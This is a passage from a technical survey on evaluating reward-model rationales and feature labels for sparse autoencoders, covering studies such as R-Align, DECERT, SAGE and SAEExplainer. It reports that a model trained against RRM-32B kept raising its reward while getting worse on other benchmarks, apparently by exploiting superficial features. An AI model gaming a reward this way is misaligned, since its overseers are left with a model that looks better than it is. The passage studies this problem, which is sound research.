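The search can miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the first step usually proposed the right attribute only if a fair share of the sampled answers had it and a fair share lacked it. The rewrites may also have changed more than the named attribute, although three rewriters agreed, which makes it less likely that the result came from how one model rewrites.

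### Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

Developers usually evaluate generative reward models by how often their verdicts match human preferences. Several 2026 studies found that models often reach the right verdict for poor reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the reasons given by human experts also appear in a model's rationale. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' comments into separate, specific points, usually between three and seven for each pair of answers. Each model listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched them to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so that a single vague statement could not earn credit several times. The score for one pair is

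rationale consistency = matched human points / all human points

In one pair, the prompt asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred answer B and made four points: answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B failed to mention playing in advance. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the four, for a score of 75%. o3-mini's reasons matched none. It praised B for its emoji and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the lengths.

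Over the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models averaged only about 0.4 on that measure. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a more lenient test. They ask only whether the rationale identifies the decisive reason in a reference explanation. Their main measure is

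spurious correctness = correct verdicts with an unsound rationale / all correct verdicts

The table gives their results on HelpSteer3, the collection of human preferences that Wang, Liu and colleagues also used:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Correct verdict and sound rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
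| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and rationales | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |

Training on verdicts alone made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate but worsened its rationales. Wang, Liu and colleagues also saw rationale consistency decline under this kind of training. Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37% when they rewarded correct verdicts only in proportion to how well the model's reasons matched the human ones.

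The quality of a reward model's rationales may affect the models trained with it. Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose verdicts are about equally accurate, to train copies of the same smaller model. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on other benchmarks while its reward continued to rise. This suggests that it was exploiting superficial features that RRM-32B favours.

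They also report that the share of cases with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale correlates at 0.947 with the quality of the trained model, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. These figures appear to cover only seven reward models, and the contrast depends largely on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81, respectively.

The reference explanations are another weakness. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined human experts' comments into one explanation. For the other two benchmarks in *R-Align*, it wrote the explanation itself after seeing which answer was supposed to win. Gemini 3 Pro also judged the rationales, so its spurious correctness of only 5.6% on HelpSteer3 isn't comparable with the other models' figures. In a check on 53 cases, its judgements agreed well with people's (F1 of 0.90).

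### Scoring a rationale without a reference

A rationale can differ from the reference and still be sound, since one answer may be better than another for several reasons. It can also resemble the reference and still contain false claims. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score rationales without a reference. Their method, DECERT, combines three scores:

- **Soundness:** whether the evidence in the answers supports each claim, and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it.
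- **Coverage:** how many of the important differences between the answers the rationale addresses. A language model lists these differences without seeing the rationale.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Decision support assumes the worst about anything that the rationale leaves out. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. On each criterion, d is 1 if answer A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 for a tie. For a verdict in favour of A, the score is

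decision support = ½ × (1 + the lowest possible value of Σ weight × d)

Suppose a rationale establishes only that A is more correct and clearer than B. B could still be better on the other two criteria, so the lowest possible sum is 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.30 − 0.25 = −0.10, and the score is 0.45. If the rationale also establishes that the answers are equally complete, the sum rises to 0.15 and the score to 0.575. The verdict is then justified even if B follows the instructions better.

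Sun and colleagues sampled several rationales for each pair of answers and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer the ones with higher scores. When every sampled verdict was correct, only the quality of the rationale distinguished the better examples from the worse. After training, the share of rationales whose conclusion did not follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The share that claimed an answer was correct without giving concrete evidence fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%.

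### Sound reasons and actual reasons

A reference explanation describes why one answer is better than another. If the reference is right and a model's rationale agrees with it, the rationale is sound. But the comparison doesn't test what the model responded to, so it can't show what caused the verdict. For example, o3 may have noticed that answer A broke the character limit and still have chosen B mainly for its layout. The reasons o3-mini gave were poor, but they may accurately describe why it chose B. Scores for soundness, coverage and decision support have the same limit, and Sun and colleagues say their results do not establish whether rationales reflect the model's decision process.

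Their data on answer order show that rationales can leave out a cause of the verdict. Swapping the two answers changed the Llama model's verdict in about 39% of cases before training and 26% after. For the Qwen model, the figures were about 32% and 19%. A rationale that refers only to the quality of the answers can't fully explain a verdict that depends on which answer came first.

Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to a generative test. They slightly edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important difference between the answers, then checked whether the rationale changed to match. For the Llama model, training raised the share of rationales that adapted from 64.5% to 88.9% and cut the share repeating a claim that was no longer true from 34.0% to 11.1%. This shows that the trained model's rationales depend on what is in the answers, but not whether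 its verdict depends on the stated reasons. The edits were not based on the model's own rationale, and the measures concern only the text of the new rationale.

A full generative test would use the model's own reasons to choose the edits, as RewardExplainer does for scalar models. For the advertisements, the tester could remove the emoji and the "Under 100 Characters" heading from B without changing the advertisements themselves. If o3-mini then chose A, its stated reasons would have been its actual ones, even though they are unsound. To test o3's reasons, the tester could shorten the advertisements in A and add the product's name. As with self-explanations, each test also needs a comparison edit to something the rationale does not mention.

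The effect of an edit is harder to detect in a verdict than in a score, because a real influence may be too weak to change which answer wins. The tester can run each version many times and compare how often each answer wins, or choose pairs on which the model's verdict already varies between runs. Half of the runs should present the answers in the opposite order, so that a preference for one position is not mistaken for an effect of the edit.

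## Choosing tests, revising explanations and reporting results

Few projects have the resources to run every test on every explanation. The choice of tests depends on how people will use the explanation, since one that is good enough for searching old records can be useless for writing new prompts.

### Matching the test to the use

Suppose a team uses a feature or a probe to flag conversations about explosives in its logs. The team needs a recognition test, and the concept should be about as rare in the test as it is in the logs. Let π be the share of conversations that concern explosives, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of all other conversations that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

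tπ / [tπ + f(1 − π)]

With π = 0.0001, a million conversations include 100 about explosives. If t = 0.95 and f = 0.0005, the detector flags 95 of them and 500 others, so only 16% of its flags are right. The same detector would look almost perfect on a test with equal numbers of conversations about explosives and about other topics.

For half of the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that it is that low, the tester would have to check about 32,000 unrelated conversations and find no false flags. Running the detector over the logs and reading a random sample of what it flags takes less work, and it estimates the share of correct flags directly. Missed cases are harder to find, because the tester has to read unflagged conversations or search for missed cases another way, such as by keyword.

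Anyone who writes test prompts, or wants to know how a model will respond to untried inputs, needs a generative test, because the records may contain no such inputs. A team that only wants to trigger a behaviour can use a narrow label with a high hit rate, even if the label leaves out other triggers. Someone predicting responses to untried inputs should also write near misses and check that the feature stays inactive on them, because these predictions can be wrong in either direction.

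Anyone who claims to have found what a feature represents is claiming that A = C, and needs both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining them as Huang and colleagues did, with precision from written text and recall from recorded text:

combined F1 = 2 × hit rate × recall / (hit rate + recall)

This score is zero if either part is zero, so it rejects both labels that Pepper and colleagues found for the CMake feature. The combined score doesn't show which part is low, so the tester should report the two parts as well.

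### Revising a label in a loop

When a label fails one test, the diagnostic table given earlier suggests what to try next. *SAGE* describes a system that automates this kind of revision:

1. A language model reads the ten recorded passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four labels. At least one must be a negative control, which states what should not activate the feature.
2. It writes a text to test each label.
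3. The system runs the text through the model under study and measures the feature's activation.
4. A language model compares the activation with the prediction. It then accepts the label, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
5. The loop continues until it has accepted or rejected every label, or has reached a limit on the number of turns.
6. A language model reviews the evidence, asks for more tests if there are gaps, and combines the accepted labels into a final description.

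GPT-5 does all of this. For comparison, GPT-5 also labelled the same features in a single pass with Neuronpedia's procedure.

One feature of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weights model, had the single-pass label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". If that were right, "won't" and "don't" should both activate the feature. SAGE tested a text with each, and the activation was zero both times. The final label describes the letters after "can" in "can't", whatever punctuation or line breaks surround the word. The first label was too broad because it covered every such contraction, while the feature activates on only one. A judge reading recorded passages could easily miss this, since every passage with "can't" contains a negative contraction.

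One contraction with n't that clearly doesn't activate the feature is enough to refute the explanation "all contractions with n't". The claim that only "can't" activates the feature needs more tests, because "couldn't", "isn't" or any other contraction might activate it too.

Another final label, for a feature of Gemma 2 2B, includes an exclusion. The feature activates on code that stops two processes from changing the same data at once, such as Python's "RLock". SAGE also tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature, so the label specifies that ordinary uses of "lock" and "unlock" have no effect. The exclusion helps a judge reject near misses and helps a writer avoid them.

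The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weights model from OpenAI. Generation is the share of written texts that exceed half of the feature's recorded maximum, and prediction is the simulation score on held-out passages:

| Layer | Generation, single pass | Generation, SAGE | Prediction, single pass | Prediction, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
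| 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

At layer 23, the single-pass labels almost never led to text that activated the feature strongly, but they still predicted recorded activations moderately well. Over 12 layers in three models, SAGE raised the average generation score from 0.30 to 0.59 and the average prediction score from 0.64 to 0.71. Much of the gain in generation is expected, because SAGE's loop keeps labels whose texts activate the feature. The smaller gain in prediction is better evidence that the labels improved, because the loop does not select for prediction.

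Each figure covers only ten features, so one unusual feature can shift a generation score by as much as 0.1. One feature could not produce the gap of 0.55 at layer 23, but one or two could produce the gap of 0.04 in prediction at layer 11. Still, SAGE was ahead on generation in all 12 layers and on prediction in 11, with a tie in the other.

It is less informative to report such gains as the share of features for which a revised label ranks first. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared one original label for each feature with up to four revised ones, using seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels and for 64% when GPT-4o mini did. But if all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the four revisions would rank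 first 80% of the time. If the revisions were nearly identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. So we can't tell from these percentages how much the revisions helped. It would be fairer to choose one revised label in advance and score it against the original on new items.

Some individual revisions are clearly useful. For example, one original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised labels added that the text was informal French.

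### Training a model to write labels

A loop like SAGE needs many calls to a language model for every feature. He, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a model, SAEExplainer, to write a label directly from a feature's direction. It first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features. It then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand other features, and a second language model wrote four texts from each candidate. A candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on any of the four texts.

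The candidate with the highest score became a preferred example for further training. The rejected example was usually the best candidate that scored at least 15% lower, so the explainer had to learn fairly fine distinctions. The researchers carried out two rounds of this training. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed as follows:

| Stage | Label | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | Naval ships and their specifications | 0% |
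| After the first round | Shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates | 80% |
| After the second round | Shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancellations and fates | 100% |

The next table compares SAEExplainer with the best of four other sources of labels, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hit rate again counts texts with activations above half of the recorded maximum. The Input score is the share of features for which five texts written to fit the label had a higher average activation than five unrelated texts. Each row covers 300 features that the explainer had not seen in training.

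| Model and layer | Hit rate, best other | Hit rate, SAEExplainer | Input score, best other | Input score, SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 40.0% | 46.1% | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 49.4% | 54.5% | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 55.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 49.7% | 52.3% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 44.4% | 53.6% | 73.3% | 82.7% |
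| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 18.8% | 26.6% | 46.7% | 51.0% |

SAEExplainer has the highest hit rate in every row, but GPT-5 and Claude both beat it on the Input score at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. It also came third behind them on one layer of an intervention test, where a judge matched labels to text a model wrote while the researchers amplified the feature. Both gaps are about two points, which chance could produce with 300 features.

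Both measures in the table are generative. For a recognition test, three human annotators each judged 50 features for every source of labels. For each feature, they read a label and two recorded texts, one that activated the feature strongly and a similar one that didn't activate it, and picked the text they thought would activate the feature. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers out of 50.

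| Source of the label | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
| Activation Oracles, another trained explainer | 31.7 |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.0 |

SAEExplainer's lead over the default labels is large. Its lead of six percentage points over Claude could be due to chance, because the standard error is about four points if the 150 judgements for each source are independent. The test is demanding for broad labels, because the wrong answer is always a near miss. A narrow label that covers only the strongest activations can still do well, because the right answer always activates the feature strongly.

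### Rewarding lists of trigger words

Using the highest activation as the training reward can favour the wrong labels. Suppose one label leads to four texts with an activation of 60 each, and another leads to one text at 135 and three at zero. The first label is far more reliable, but the second gets more than twice the reward. The reward also doesn't measure whether a label leaves out active passages.

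A label that lists several trigger words can raise the highest activation, because the writer then puts those words into the same sentence. This seems to have happened with SAEExplainer's label for the feature that responds to the programming language Dart. The text that reached an activation of 135.54, above the recorded maximum of 80.589, had five of the label's terms in one sentence. Such labels also have an advantage on the Input score, because its prompt tells the writer to include words from the label.

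He, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between maximum activation and broad meaning. When they raised the number of candidate labels from two to ten, the hit rate increased, but the labels became steadily worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. With more candidates to choose from, training is more likely to find a narrow label that produces one very high activation.

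A specific label still scores poorly if it is wrong. One feature's label changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the tag that opens a table footnote, and then to the tags for superscript text. The second label was more specific than the first, but both had a hit rate of zero. The third had a hit rate of 100%.

A safer reward would count how many of the texts activate the feature and give no extra credit for exceeding the recorded maximum. It would also include recall on recorded passages from the whole activation range, so that a label loses credit if it omits the feature's weaker activations or a second trigger.

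### Labels in a restricted language

Plain language makes it hard to decide what belongs to the label set. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced it with a small pattern language, modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three building blocks:

- a symbol, which matches an exact string, such as "color";
- a lexeme, which matches a word in all its forms, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring";
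- a field, which matches anything in a category, so that the field "color" covers "red" and "blue".

A label can put these blocks in sequence, offer alternatives, make a block optional, or limit a pattern to a context such as politics. The label for a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m." is

`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

The researchers had GPT-4o mini write labels in this language and in plain language for 100 features from every layer of two models. For one of the models, they used two sizes of autoencoder. The table compares the patterns with the better of two plain-language methods. Clarity is the generative measure from Puri and colleagues, while detection (scored here by balanced accuracy) and purity are recognition measures.

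| Features | Clarity, plain | Clarity, patterns | Detection, plain | Detection, patterns | Purity, plain | Purity, patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger autoencoder | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that patterns are as accurate as plain language holds only for the generative measure. The patterns score lower on both recognition measures in every row. They may be too narrow, which has little effect on a generative score, or the judge may sometimes misread a notation it has just learned from a short description. Using the stronger GPT-4o to write and judge the labels raised detection for patterns only from 0.81 to 0.82, so the smaller model's weakness is probably not the main cause.

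Patterns are more consistent than plain-language labels. When the researchers labelled the same feature repeatedly from different samples of the passages that activate it, the patterns were identical 34% of the time, while the better plain-language method never produced the same label twice.

In one generative test, 24 AI experts read labels for 12 features. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. Labels written as patterns scored as well as or better than plain-language labels on nine of the 12 features.

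For the "p.m." feature, everyone who read the pattern included "p.m." in their phrases, but one reader of the plain label thought it meant any time in the evening. Another feature's plain label was that "expected to" often indicates anticipation about future events, so one participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly.

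Plain-language labels did better where the pattern was too short. One feature activates on days of the week in full sentences. Many people who read its pattern for days of the week wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. People who read the plain-language label, which mentioned "specific events", wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more. A tester could keep the advantages of both by giving a pattern with a sentence about the context.

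### What to report

The choices a tester makes can affect a score more than the thing under test. van der Ben and colleagues found that the corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording together accounted for more of the variation in recognition scores than the design of the autoencoder did. In one model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. They propose a minimum reporting checklist for such scores. A checklist that covers generative tests as well would include:

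1. **Both scores for the same label.** Give the label word for word, with its recognition score and its generative score.
2. **How the tester chose the inputs.** For recorded text, name the corpus, the length of the passages, the range of activations and the kind of inactive text. For written text, give the prompt and the activation threshold, and state whether the writer could use the label's own words. Name the models that wrote the label, judged the passages and wrote the texts.
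3. **Controls.** Give the score of a shuffled label and of the best explanation-free rule on the same items, as Chen recommends, and the hit rate of control texts.
4. **Sample size.** Give the number of features, of passages per feature and of written texts per label, with the spread over repeated draws.
5. **Separate data for selecting and scoring.** State which passages and texts the tester used to write or revise the label, which to choose between candidates, and which for the final score.

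The last item matters most for loops and trained explainers, which may try dozens of texts before choosing a label. Pepper and colleagues chose each label on one set of scores and then scored the chosen label again. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that search for a feature to match a given concept. An agent can test up to 64 of its own texts at a time, but the benchmark scores the feature it submits on a separate evaluation set that the agent never sees.

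An entry for the "can't" feature might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | The ending of "can't", directly after "can" |
| Recall | 178 of 200 held-out active passages (89%), 20 from each tenth of the activation range |
| False positives | 0 of 200 random inactive passages; 8 of 200 inactive passages with other contractions |
| Hit rate | 91 of 100 written texts above zero; 84 above half of the recorded maximum |
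| Controls | Another feature's label accepts 3 of the 200 active passages; 2 of 100 texts written from other labels activate the feature |
| Spread | Recall between 86% and 92% over five draws |
| Data | Revised on 40 earlier texts; all passages and texts in the final scores are new |
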